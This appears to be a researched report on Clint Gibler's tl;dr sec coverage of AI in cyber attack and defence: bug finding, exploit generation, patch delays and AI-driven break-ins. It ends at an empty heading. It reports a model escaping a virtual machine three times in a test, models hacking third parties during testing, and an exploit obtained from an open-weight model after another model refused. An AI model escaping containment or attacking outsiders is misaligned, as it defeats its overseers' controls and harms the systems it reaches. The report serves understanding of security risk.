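# Clint Gibler on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders

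## Who Clint Gibler is and where he states his views

Clint Gibler is a computer security researcher who writes *tl;dr sec*, a free weekly newsletter on security research, and has led OpenAI's cybersecurity work since June 2026. The newsletter's archive page, *Newsletter*, puts his readership at more than 90,000 security professionals. Much of what he shares with them bears on an old argument in the field about whether a change in technology shifts the attacker–defender balance, meaning how hard it is to break into computer systems compared with protecting them. The argument is now about AI, which can search code for flaws and write attacks, but can also do much of the checking and repairing that security teams lack the staff for.

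Gibler has spent his career on the defending side. He earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Davis, and became a research director at NCC Group, a global security consultancy. According to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Clint Gibler*, he helped companies there automate their security work and carried out penetration tests, which are break-ins that clients pay for to find their own weaknesses. He then became head of security research at Semgrep (formerly r2c), whose tools scan source code for flaws.

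### The move to OpenAI

He announced his new job in issue #332 of tl;dr sec, *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*. An OpenAI recruiter had approached him while he was, by his account, very happy at Semgrep and not looking. He was persuaded partly by the people. Several future colleagues told him, unprompted, that as models improve they feel a moral responsibility to help secure the world's software, and after joining he judged that they meant it. He added that OpenAI had "easily already spent millions" on securing open-source software and critical infrastructure without seeking publicity, though he gave no breakdown. Mike Aiello, a former chief information security officer of Goldman Sachs, joined alongside him.

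The reason most relevant to the attacker–defender balance is technical. Gibler has long argued for software that is secure by design, meaning developers build it so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur, instead of fixing flaws one at a time. He wrote that at OpenAI this goal felt tractable in a way it never had before, and that he was optimistic about the next few years.

He also promised that the newsletter would keep covering good work from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and the same issue carried an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for misusing its Claude models in cyber operations. He has kept covering Anthropic since then, though work by his employer, OpenAI, appears in more headlines. Of the twelve issues that tl;dr sec lists between 13 August and 12 November 2026, one has an Anthropic report on the misuse of Claude in its headline, and at least three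 have OpenAI's own work. Two of those three feature OpenAI's account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the third features a pipeline that found 948 flaws in Linux. Headlines are only a crude measure of what an issue contains.

### One bug from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. In September 2026, Gibler described what happened to one in issue #345 of tl;dr sec, *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. The flaw was in cohttp, a library that programs written in the language OCaml use to handle web traffic. It was a "path traversal" bug, which meant that a request containing an altered file path could reach files outside the folder a web server is meant to share. Until a fix exists, such a flaw is called a zero-day. Usually there is no fix because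 the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who shipped the fix, did know. Within ten minutes of his opening a pull request, a public proposal to change the code, somebody was probing his web server with the exact pattern of the bug. To get in, an attacker would still need an exploit, the working code or steps that turn a vulnerability into a break-in. Madhavapeddy found that getting one now takes little effort. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused to write the exploit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote it in under a minute from a vague description. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means the company publishes their parameters and anyone can run them without its controls.

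The patch went into cohttp 6.3.0. From then on the flaw was an N-day, meaning it was publicly known and fixed but not yet patched everywhere. This stage can last a long time for a library because other people's products include its code. Each product's maker has to adopt the new version and ship an update, and each customer has to install it.

Many reported vulnerabilities are false positives, meaning they turn out not to be real. Triage is sorting reports into real and false, urgent and minor. When people talk about AI doing any of this, they increasingly mean an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output.

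### Which words are his

Gibler's item on the cohttp bug summarises Madhavapeddy's post in two paragraphs, then gives Gibler's own view after a light-bulb emoji. The same distinction matters for reading the rest of the newsletter. The sentence saying that keeping a bug quiet until the fix is ready no longer works, because exploitation now comes before the patch, is part of the summary, although Gibler doesn't attribute it to Madhavapeddy there. After the emoji, Gibler calls ten minutes "insane", says he has been thinking about the problem, and predicts that it will get worse in the coming months.

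The light bulb marks a comment as Gibler's own, but these comments don't always take a position. One is a joke about his bedroom posters. In his entry on Anthropic's study of banned accounts, Gibler summarised the company's argument that MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, needs new categories for attacks that AI runs by itself. His own comment called the work really cool and valuable to the community but didn't address the argument about the catalogue.

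Paid items are a third kind of text. Under tl;dr sec's sponsorship terms, sponsors' blurbs appear in a clearly separate section, buy no influence over the rest of the issue and carry no official endorsement. The same issue may include an unflattering article about a sponsor. In practice the separation is less strict. All four full-length sponsor items in issues #332 and #345 end with a favourable remark in Gibler's chatty first person, such as "Wow I really like this!" for Harmonic Security, which sells a tool that tracks how employees use AI. Issue #345 also has a sponsored link in the middle of an ordinary list, marked with an asterisk. Gibler may mean every one of these compliments, but he routinely compliments advertisers, so the remarks are no evidence of what he thinks about attackers and defenders.

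Gibler states his own views in the light-bulb comments, his opening notes to readers, the editorial asides in his longer guides, and his talks. His choice of what to summarise shows what he finds interesting, not what he agrees with.

His employers' business also matters because both have sold security products that use AI. Semgrep's product, Semgrep Assistant, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Gibler listed it in his 2023 guide, tl;dr sec's *AI and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, and included its 95% positive feedback from early users. In the next entry, he pointed out that Semgrep had done what a competitor was advertising as a "first" a month before the competitor did. OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *Fortune*'s *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

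A company that sells AI for defence gains both when customers fear AI attacks and when they believe AI can stop them, so neither Gibler's alarm nor his optimism conflicts with an employer's commercial interests. His remarks about the limits of AI tools deserve extra weight because they could work against those interests. In that same 2023 guide, for example, when Semgrep Assistant was already on the market, he told readers to be sceptical of anyone claiming that language models can find every vulnerability.

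### What others expect

Daniel Miessler, a security writer whom Gibler calls a friend, gave one of the clearest answers to the question in July 2023. In *Who Will AI Help More*, Miessler (2023) argued that AI will help attackers first and defenders later because defenders need more context. A defender's AI is most useful when it can process information about the company's networks, applications, users and policies all at once, and no model at the time could handle anything so complicated. Attackers could start automating their work immediately, using whatever a target reveals in public. Miessler expected their advantage to last three to five years. After that, he expected defenders to gain the advantage because their AI systems would have internal context that attackers lacked.

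Miessler's forecast puts the change between mid-2026 and mid-2028, counting from the date of the post. He called the range a guess and limited it to the most capable organisations; attackers keep their lead over targets that lack such a system. The forecast is hard to refute, because any defender who still loses can be said to have lacked context. In September 2026 Miessler added a note that attackers' biggest edge is now the bureaucracy defenders have to work inside. This is a different obstacle from the one in his original argument, because even a model that understands a company perfectly does not help much if the company takes weeks to approve a change.

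The cryptographer Bruce Schneier quoted the forecast at length and wrote "I agree" (Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*). One of his readers objected that there are always many more ways to break something than to build it properly, and that inside knowledge doesn't change this. Another thought AI mainly lets people carry out simple attacks they could not manage before, in which case the remedy is ordinary good security rather than a defending AI.

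*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives no single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature for why attackers have the advantage and nine for why defenders do, added 48 propositions about the nature of cyber conflict, and asked how each would change as AI advances. Attackers, for example, need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. Lohn found 44 likely effects of AI, which point in different directions. One difficulty is that the balance has no agreed unit. It could be measured in money, damage or coercive power, and even for money, earlier estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

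Lohn points out that defenders can often run more capable AI than attackers, who may be limited to the computing power of the machines they have broken into. This favours the defence, though perhaps less than it did in April 2025. In a laboratory test that tl;dr sec summarised in September 2026, self-spreading programs ran year-old open-weight models on the machines they had taken over, and infected 61.8% of a 33-machine network in seven days. Lohn also makes a point that counts against Miessler's view, which is that an AI system that has absorbed everything about an organisation is itself worth stealing, and a thief would get that context with it.

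Lohn describes the assessments as preliminary, and they sort arguments rather than report measurements. According to the study, a defensive advantage would depend on AI reliably doing the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and letting them keep pace with faster discovery of vulnerabilities. CSET calls that outcome possible but "far from guaranteed".

Gibler's employer, OpenAI, describes nearly the opposite timing to Miessler. Its October 2026 paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period for getting advanced AI to defenders before strong attack capabilities become widely available. In OpenAI's view, defenders have a head start that they could lose, while Miessler thinks they start behind and catch up.

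Gibler has published no comparable theory. The most likely place for one is the 2023 guide, where he set out to reason about where things may be headed, but he developed only one subject under that heading, reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works. His February 2024 post on AI fraud, tl;dr sec's *AI, Deepfakes, and Phishing*, is a set of notes with a promise to write "a nice narrative tying everything together" soon. Later that year he summarized more than 60 conference talks on AI for tl;dr sec, and that work consists almost entirely of other people's ideas. Guests wrote eleven of the twelve longer posts from 2024 and 2025 in tl;dr sec's *Blog* list, and the twelfth is his post on fraud. His explanation for joining OpenAI was also a short version of a full post he had started but not finished.

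So this report must draw his view of whether AI helps attackers or defenders from remarks a few lines long, each prompted by whatever he was reading that week. Their dates matter because the models he judged in 2023 were far weaker than the ones he writes about now.

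## How his judgement of AI bug finding changed

### From vendors' claims to datasets

In spring 2023 Gibler opened issue #175 of tl;dr sec, *The Future of Security Engineering, Awesome Kubernetes Threat Detection, ChatGPT Plugins*, by calling himself a long-time AI sceptic. He was sceptical because many vendors had "drastically overclaimed" what AI did for their products, and at some companies the "AI" was really low-cost analysts in another country. But he was already giving up that position. He still didn't think AI was a silver bullet, but the progress of the past year or two had become impossible to ignore. He didn't say there whether a model could find a bug.

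The next issue of tl;dr sec, *Cloud Security Atlas, Semgrep + AI, Finding Malicious PyPi packages*, covered the launch of Semgrep Assistant. A conventional scanner still looked for the bugs, and GPT-4 reviewed the results, flagged likely false positives and suggested fixes.

That was a sensible division of labour, going by the studies Gibler collected in his 2023 guide at tl;dr sec. GP Sandhu ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over 2,740 Java files from a standard test set. Both models caught many of the real flaws, GPT-4 especially, but also raised many false alarms. The GPT-3.5 scan cost $5 and the GPT-4 scan about $100. Chris Anley of NCC Group, Gibler's old employer, told people not to use ChatGPT for security code review at all, because it doesn't really work but can fool you into thinking it does. The consultancy Trail of Bits tried OpenAI's models on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain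 and often control money) and found no good way to tell whether one prompt was better than another.

Gibler thought the Trail of Bits post was probably the best he had seen, and complained that some of the others had "pretty poor methodologies". He also expected a lot of improvement. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, made a firmer distinction that year. He said AI suited work where breadth matters and mistakes are acceptable, but was weak at work that demands mastery and correctness, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day in the iPhone's operating system.

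Gibler's later memory of the period matches what he wrote at the time. CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) carried a panel from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, where he said the GPT-3.5 era had offered "glimmers" of something practically useful. He was talking about AI in general, including coding and office work, and by then he worked for OpenAI, which made GPT-3.5.

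By 2024 he was asking for proper measurements of AI bug finding. Issue #239 of tl;dr sec, *LLM Vulnerability Detection, APT Reports, Learn Exploit Development*, summarised two attempts. The first was eyeballvul, a benchmark by Timothée Chauvin that tests whether a model that can read very long texts will find the known vulnerabilities in an entire codebase. It contained more than 24,000 vulnerabilities from over 5,000 software projects. Chauvin updates it every week with newly published flaws, which matters because a model may remember older ones from its training. The benchmark includes only published flaws, so anything else a model reports could be a false positive or a real bug that nobody knew about.

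The second study, LLM4Vuln, examined why models miss flaws. A model may reason badly about the code it is given, or it may reason well but lack information it needs, such as a function defined in another file or background knowledge about that type of flaw. To separate these causes, the researchers tried different combinations of extra knowledge, context and prompts. They tested GPT-4, Mixtral and Code Llama on 75 known smart contract vulnerabilities and 4,950 scenarios. They also tried the approach in two bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and found nine zero-days that earned a little over $1,000.

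Gibler contrasted this work with the usual standard, which he summed up as "#vibes" from one-off experiments. He wanted researchers to be able to say, "I have a rigorous dataset demonstrating in which contexts my approach works". He also wanted to know how much each factor affected the results.

A striking one-off came in mid-2025, when the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. tl;dr sec put the finding in the headline of issue #281, *Free AI Red Teaming Labs, Cloud Security Roadmaps, o3 Finds 0-day*. Heelan stressed in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that he had used no scaffolding or tools. By then Gibler was enjoying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In tl;dr sec's *fwd:cloudsec Talk Recordings, How Figma Only Runs Approved Software*, he estimated that it made him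 five to ten times faster at prototyping, though it still made mistakes and sometimes wrote 200 lines where 20 would do.

### Large numbers with pieces missing

In March 2026, two AI companies published bug-finding results too extensive to dismiss as a one-off. Gibler covered both in issue #319 of tl;dr sec, *AI is Eating Security, BSidesSF & RSA, Claude Finds Firefox 0-days*.

One was OpenAI's Codex Security, an agent that finds and fixes bugs. It first writes a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want from a program and how they could get it. Then it searches the code, when possible tests suspected flaws in a sealed-off environment, and proposes patches. OpenAI reported that in 30 days the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in outside projects and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding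 per 1,500 commits. OpenAI also said that false positive rates had fallen by more than half.

Gibler called it cool work by a smart team, but he wrote that counting findings is like reporting a scanner's raw output. He wanted to know how many of the findings were real, what kinds of flaw they were, how many projects they were in, and whether anyone still maintained or used those projects. He also criticised the claim about false positives, because halving a very large number can still leave a very large number. If a tool reports 100 real bugs and 10,000 false ones, halving the false ones still leaves 98% of the reports wrong. He also asked how OpenAI knew that the rate had fallen, since somebody would have to check the findings by hand to establish which were real.

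Gibler still worked for Semgrep at the time, so he had a commercial reason to look hard at a new competitor, but his questions are good ones. OpenAI named well-known projects, including OpenSSH and Chromium, in which the agent had found critical flaws. Some of the findings clearly mattered, then, but these examples don't show how much a typical finding mattered.

The other result came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. This was the kind of check by maintainers that Gibler had found lacking in OpenAI's figures. Anthropic then tested whether Claude could write exploits. It gave the model 350 attempts and a program that checked whether each one worked. Two did, but only in a test setup without some of the browser's normal protections. The test cost $4,000 in model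 usage. In his summary, Gibler concluded that Claude was better at finding bugs than at writing exploits, "as of today".

In 2023 he had warned readers about people who claimed too much for AI bug finding, but now he expected a flood of bugs. In his comment, he said the study gave defenders some idea of the timing and cost of the "likely upcoming vulnpocalypse", in which finding bugs keeps getting cheaper. He still ended with another list of gaps. Anthropic had given the cost of the exploit test but not of the search that found the 22 bugs, and had left out the false positive rate and the hours people spent on triage.

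In the same issue, Gibler gave an example of what he wanted instead, writing "More like this please" about tests by Scott Behrens and Justice Cassel of Netflix. They had compared several ways of setting up AI agents to search their company's code, such as one general agent against a group of specialised ones. For each, they gave the precision (the share of reported bugs that are real), the recall (the share of real bugs that the system reports) and the cost. They also released code so that others could repeat the tests.

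### Mythos Preview and the end of scarce attention

The "as of today" assessment held for about a month. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, and Gibler covered it at length in issue #323 of tl;dr sec, *Anthropic Mythos, Security Program Politics, Vulnerability Research is Cooked*. Anthropic had given the model 100 publicly known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out the ones an attacker might be able to use. The model picked 40, and when Anthropic asked it to write a working exploit for each, more than half of the attempts succeeded. This test used known flaws in Linux and the earlier one was on a browser, so the two success rates don't measure the same thing, but it had become hard to argue that models could find bugs but rarely exploit them.

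The search for new bugs used fairly simple scaffolding. Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated container and had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each concentrating on one promising file, and a final pass sorted through their reports. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand runs cost roughly $20,000 and found one critical bug and several dozen other issues. According to Anthropic, the oldest bug the model had found by then was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD.

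In the same issue, Gibler recommended an excellent post by Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, with a theory about why such bugs survive. Ptacek argues that very few people can write exploits at the highest level, and they have spent their time on valuable targets such as Chrome. Other software has been safe partly because nobody that good was looking at it. Ptacek calls this "a scarcity of elite attention". He argues that language models remove the scarcity because they have been trained on huge amounts of source code and every documented type of bug, and because much of the work is patient pattern matching. He expects the attention to spread to everything from databases to printers. Keeping source code secret won't help, since agents can work from the finished program. The OpenBSD bug is, if anything, more worrying than his theory would suggest, because OpenBSD's developers are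 known for caring about security.

Ptacek also predicted that serious, verified reports would overwhelm the volunteers who maintain open-source software. This differs from the problem Gibler keeps raising, which is false positives. Maintainers can discard those, but they have to fix real bugs, so a more accurate tool could leave them with more work. Something like this happened in 2026 to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Its yearly release came two months late, and the programmer Simon Willison blamed the delay mainly on the flurry of issues from what he called the "AI-reported vulnerability apocalypse".

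Anthropic responded to its own model, Mythos Preview, by launching Project Glasswing. It gave more than 40 organisations that build critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model and $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Gibler welcomed the money and predicted that models from several labs would keep getting better at security work, but that the labs would mostly limit those abilities to trusted parties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber fits this prediction, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote the cohttp exploit, doesn't because it is freely available.

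Anthropic's best evidence for the quality of Mythos's bug reports came from 198 that outside experts had reviewed by hand. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. On that basis Anthropic projected more than a thousand further critical bugs. But agreement about severity doesn't show what share of everything the model reported was false. Gibler linked to a critique by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, who raised this objection among others. She pointed out that Anthropic did not discuss false positive rates, say in detail how much human checking the results had needed, or compare Mythos with existing tools. *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security*, from the security company Intel 471, similarly argued that nobody can estimate what this kind of bug finding costs in practice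 without baseline figures, and that nobody outside can check the results without access to the model.

I think most security engineers would agree that the point about existing tools is the strongest, because a company choosing how to spend its budget needs to know what the new model finds that a cheaper scanner would miss.

Gibler did not take it up. He asked for a bit more on model costs, false positives and human involvement. Otherwise, he thought the write-up was "great" and its level of detail pretty good.

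### Thirty false alarms and one real bug

Two months later an experiment by John McIntosh illustrated the problem of false positives. One of the bugs Mythos Preview had found was in FreeBSD, another operating system, and it let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. McIntosh wanted to know whether small open-weight models could find it too. According to Gibler's summary in issue #332 of tl;dr sec, McIntosh ran two models on his own hardware, using an existing analysis pipeline from the company AISLE. They found the bug, but the pipeline also passed along 30 false positives, so only 1 report in 31 was real.

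McIntosh kept the same model but added a step to the scaffolding, in which the model had to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and control the data going into it. The false positives fell from 30 to 5 and the real bug stayed on the list, so 1 report in 6 was now real. If each report takes a person an hour to check, finding the real bug now takes at most 6 hours instead of 31.

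This small experiment involves only one bug, and McIntosh knew beforehand that it existed, whereas Anthropic did not when it had Mythos Preview search. A filter that keeps one real bug might discard others. Still, the experiment shows that better scaffolding can partly substitute for a better model. Heelan's zero-day shows that a better model can also make up for a lack of scaffolding, since o3 found it without any.

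Gibler, who had just left a security vendor for an AI lab, used the experiment to settle an argument between the two groups. He wrote that AI labs try to convince you that the model is all you need, while security vendors say it's all in the scaffolding. He thought the model, the prompts, the scaffolding and the amount you are willing to spend all matter. A better model can give the same results with less scaffolding, and improving both gives better results than improving the model alone. For him, the main question was "how much risk reduction are you getting at what price?"

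### New techniques, and 948 flaws in Linux

In the April issue, Gibler had summarised Devansh Batham's argument that inventing a new type of attack is less different than it seems from finding another example of a known type of bug, because most "new" kinds of vulnerability are fresh combinations of familiar parts. Gibler thought Batham made an interesting case. In September, he covered work by James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, in issue #346, which he headlined "Can AI Do Novel Security Research?"

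Kettle answers yes in *Can AI do novel security research?*, which describes an autonomous system that invented new ways to exploit differences in how web servers determine where one request ends and the next begins. The techniques worked against live systems belonging to banks and governments. However, Kettle had built his own research method into the system. The podcast Risky Business reported that it generates and tests tens of thousands of possible techniques, that some of the successful ones had never occurred to Kettle, and that a single prompt won't produce the same result. So the system fits what Gibler had written in June about scaffolding, and it also supports Batham's view.

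The largest result so far comes from Gibler's own employer. Issue #353, in November 2026, led with a system that had found 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes agents that search for candidate bugs, and further stages that confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put that at about $1,280 per flaw and reported that the agents, running on an unreleased model, had built a working exploit for every one.

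This answers much of what Gibler had asked about Codex Security in March. OpenAI gave a total cost, and a working exploit is close to the best proof that a bug is real. At Black Hat, he had argued that such proof is useful in practice because a company with 10,000 possible vulnerabilities can fix the dangerous ones first if it can show which ones an attacker could really use.

The $1.2 million covers only the models, however, not the people who built the system or the maintainers who must review its patches. People were also already discussing a third of the 948 flaws in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

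Gibler thought AI could do far more in 2026 than he did in 2023, and the evidence had grown too. He still asks for costs and false positive rates, and this matters more now that the tools work, because a defender has to go through everything the tools report.

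## Faster exploits, slow patching and AI-assisted fraud

After a bug is confirmed, someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Gibler thinks attackers are doing well at this stage. In his September 2026 comment on the cohttp bug, in tl;dr sec, he wrote that these are "tough times right now" because people are finding vulnerabilities faster, patching is difficult and needs human work, users are slow to install patches, and turning a patch or a hint into an exploit has become quick and easy. He predicted that the problem "may hit hard over the next few months", but made no claim there about who wins in the long run.

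### What happened with cohttp

Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that Claude Fable found the bug and that the report reached him privately on Slack through the trading firm Jane Street. He was responsible for fixing the bug, but Fable refused when he asked it to check the same code for related problems. He attributed the refusal to his lack of access to Project Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related issues, and his agent tried the exploit only on a server he was running locally.

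He then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. Ten minutes after he posted the fix, probes arrived containing file paths with some characters replaced by numeric codes, a common way to get a forbidden path past a filter.

Madhavapeddy showed that an agent can get from a rough description of a bug to an exploit, although he already knew that the description was true. The second finding, that strangers probed his site, is weaker than it looks. They could read the actual fix, so they didn't have to work from a rumour. Automated scanners also try path traversal on web servers all the time, so some of the timing could be coincidence, though he recognised the exact pattern of his bug.

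There is better evidence that hints help. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models.

He also cites figures for the mean time to exploit, the average time from a patch to the first attack. It was about 63 days in 2018–19, fell below zero in 2024 and is now −7, so the average first attack comes a week before the patch. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull this average down, so attackers don't necessarily get to every bug first. AI also can't explain most of the fall, because when the figure dropped below zero, researchers were still working out why models missed bugs that were already public. Recent cases are better evidence of speed. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool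 for writing Python programs, 9 hours after the public advisory, though nobody had published an exploit.

How easily a patch can be turned into an exploit depends on the target, and a path traversal bug in a small library is close to the easiest case. Elastic's *patch diff to system* describes a researcher's attempt to build a working exploit from one of Microsoft's January 2026 Windows patches. Two of the world's best exploit developers had shown nearly three years earlier that people could do this quickly. The researcher wanted to know whether language models put it within reach of less gifted people, and concluded that they do. Chrome was much harder. In Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit*, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, over 22 sessions, before it found a combination that worked. It never managed to exploit one bug that its human partner knew how to exploit.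 Mythos Preview later did well on known Linux flaws, so this kind of difficulty may not last.

### Hiding a fix, or outrunning the attackers

Madhavapeddy considered three remedies, and tl;dr sec summarised the flaw in each.

The first is to prepare the fix in secret. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, offers temporary private copies for this purpose, but the automated tests that normally run on every change don't run there, so a maintainer has to choose between keeping a patch secret and testing it that way. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have the same complaint. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), they effectively won't use the private copies because the tests are missing, though this is no big obstacle for them given how they already handle vulnerabilities.

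Another remedy is to ship fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome. Google can do this because Chrome is a single program that it updates itself, whereas the maintainers of a library like cohttp don't control updates to the programs that use it.

Finally, large cloud providers can block an attack before it reaches the vulnerable software by adding a rule to the networks that carry their customers' traffic, but an open-source project has no such network. According to the newsletter's summary, every option leaves the small maintainer at a disadvantage.

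Some maintainers have tried a fourth approach, publishing the fix without drawing attention to it. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Obenour, 2026) quotes an April message in which the developer Willy Tarreau said he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. Tarreau now removes unneeded details from the notes on each change and releases the fix immediately.

Gibler has covered evidence that this may not work for long. In tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, he summarised a test in which Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits challenged GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from the real one. The model escaped three times in about 12 hours of work. One escape combined a known flaw with a bug fix that nobody had labelled as security-related. Gibler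 highlighted the model's ability to find and use security fixes "even when they're not documented".

### The wait for a patch

The shortage is easiest to see in the human work of patching. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. Rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood said about three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, which is roughly 30 real problems in a month. They took up a huge amount of his time even though he used AI to sort the reports and draft fixes. GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a vulnerability its public identification number, up from two or three days.

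Bug bounty programmes have slowed down too, partly because low-quality AI submissions are overwhelming the platforms. According to tl;dr sec, Shubham Shah, the top-ranked researcher in Uber's public programme, waited 12 days for a reply to a serious report, when he used to wait one to three.

A patch protects users only after they install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already using, which should be the most urgent kind. Gibler called this delay "The Patchless Window" in the headline of issue #354 in November, and described it as the critical gap between a patch becoming public and defenders responding.

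Faster exploits make that gap more dangerous even if defenders get no slower. Suppose attackers need 63 days to produce an exploit after a patch comes out. A company that installs the patch on day 87 is exposed for 24 days. If attackers need ten minutes, the same company is exposed for almost all 87 days. The two figures come from different datasets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why Gibler counts slow installation and quick exploits together.

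Some users wait even longer for fixes because they run "stable" releases of Linux, as many organisations do. Maintainers of these releases avoid new software versions and copy individual security fixes back into the old ones. Issue #354 also reported that such releases may be missing many patches. One of Dinaburg's three escapes used a known flaw whose fix had not yet reached his version of Linux.

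However, slow patching isn't always dangerous. In a paid item in tl;dr sec, the monitoring company Datadog said that 87% of organisations were running at least one known, exploitable vulnerability, but that only 18% of the findings labelled critical were still critical after it checked factors such as whether the software loaded the faulty code and whether outsiders could reach it. Datadog sells that kind of check, but its point is reasonable because a company can often leave the other findings until later.

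October and November were certainly bad. In *Why Johnny Can't Patch*, Farquhar (2026) lists widely publicised flaws in PHP, Nginx, Ruby and Java, and then PHP again, within about a month. Farquhar, who has spent almost 25 years finding and fixing vulnerabilities in corporate networks, says the pace strained the industry. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) go much further and call this the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. Their list of recent trouble includes breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies, but also a Microsoft outage and a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade. The last two are hardly evidence of more hacking. Gibler's prediction was vague enough that a bad autumn fits it, and neither list shows how much of the damage came from AI.

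### Break-ins by agents

The attacks Gibler has covered are better evidence of what criminals do with AI. In March 2026, tl;dr sec's *Unprompted Talk Summaries, AI Bot Hacking GitHub Actions* reported on a bot that was autonomously attacking the automated jobs that software projects run on GitHub. According to Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026), the bot, called hackerbot-claw, hit projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security. It stole access tokens and took over the repository of Trivy, a popular security scanner. tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks* covered break-ins with no criminal behind them, in which models from Anthropic and Meta hacked third parties during testing.

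Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, which Gibler shared in June, drew on more cases. It is good evidence that people use commercial models in cyber operations. But it covers only users Anthropic caught, and leaves out anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers. A count of banned accounts also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

Two stories Gibler covered in the autumn make that gap matter more. In September he headlined issue #347 "AI Agents Hacking Companies for $25", referring to an attacker who used freely available scaffolding. In November he wrote "ARTEX be hacking errybody up in here" to introduce ARTEX, the lead item in issue #354.

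ARTEX is an open-source program, released in July 2026, that directs a group of agents through a complete penetration test, from studying the target to copying out its data. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Investigators know the attackers used ARTEX because the security company CrowdStrike recovered its settings and session records from the attackers' own machines. The attackers looked for places where a bank's systems returned sensitive information, swapped in other customers' or businesses' identifiers to see which were valid, and repeated the queries in bulk. Later in October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state,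 had used ARTEX to compromise an application from the software company ConnectWise.

According to Vehent, these campaigns used mid-tier open-weight models and no zero-days. They don't fit well with Gibler's explanation of why times are tough. His four reasons describe a race to exploit or patch known bugs, but the best-documented attacks he has covered got in another way. If a bank's system shows a customer's records to anyone who types in the right number, for example, the flaw is in the bank's own software, and no outside patch is coming. The campaigns do support a broader version of his worry, that AI makes ordinary attacks easy to repeat.

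The campaigns also show that a developer can do little once such a tool is out. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after GitHub had removed the program. Some of these may belong to researchers or legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers. The self-spreading programs from the laboratory test would be even harder to stop, and they cost the attacker nothing per infection.

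But attackers' tools also have bugs. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes how two security teams got a targeted system to run code in the part of ARTEX that holds its user's credentials. An attacker who uses an agent against thousands of strangers also lets all of them send data to it.

### What the strongest models can do

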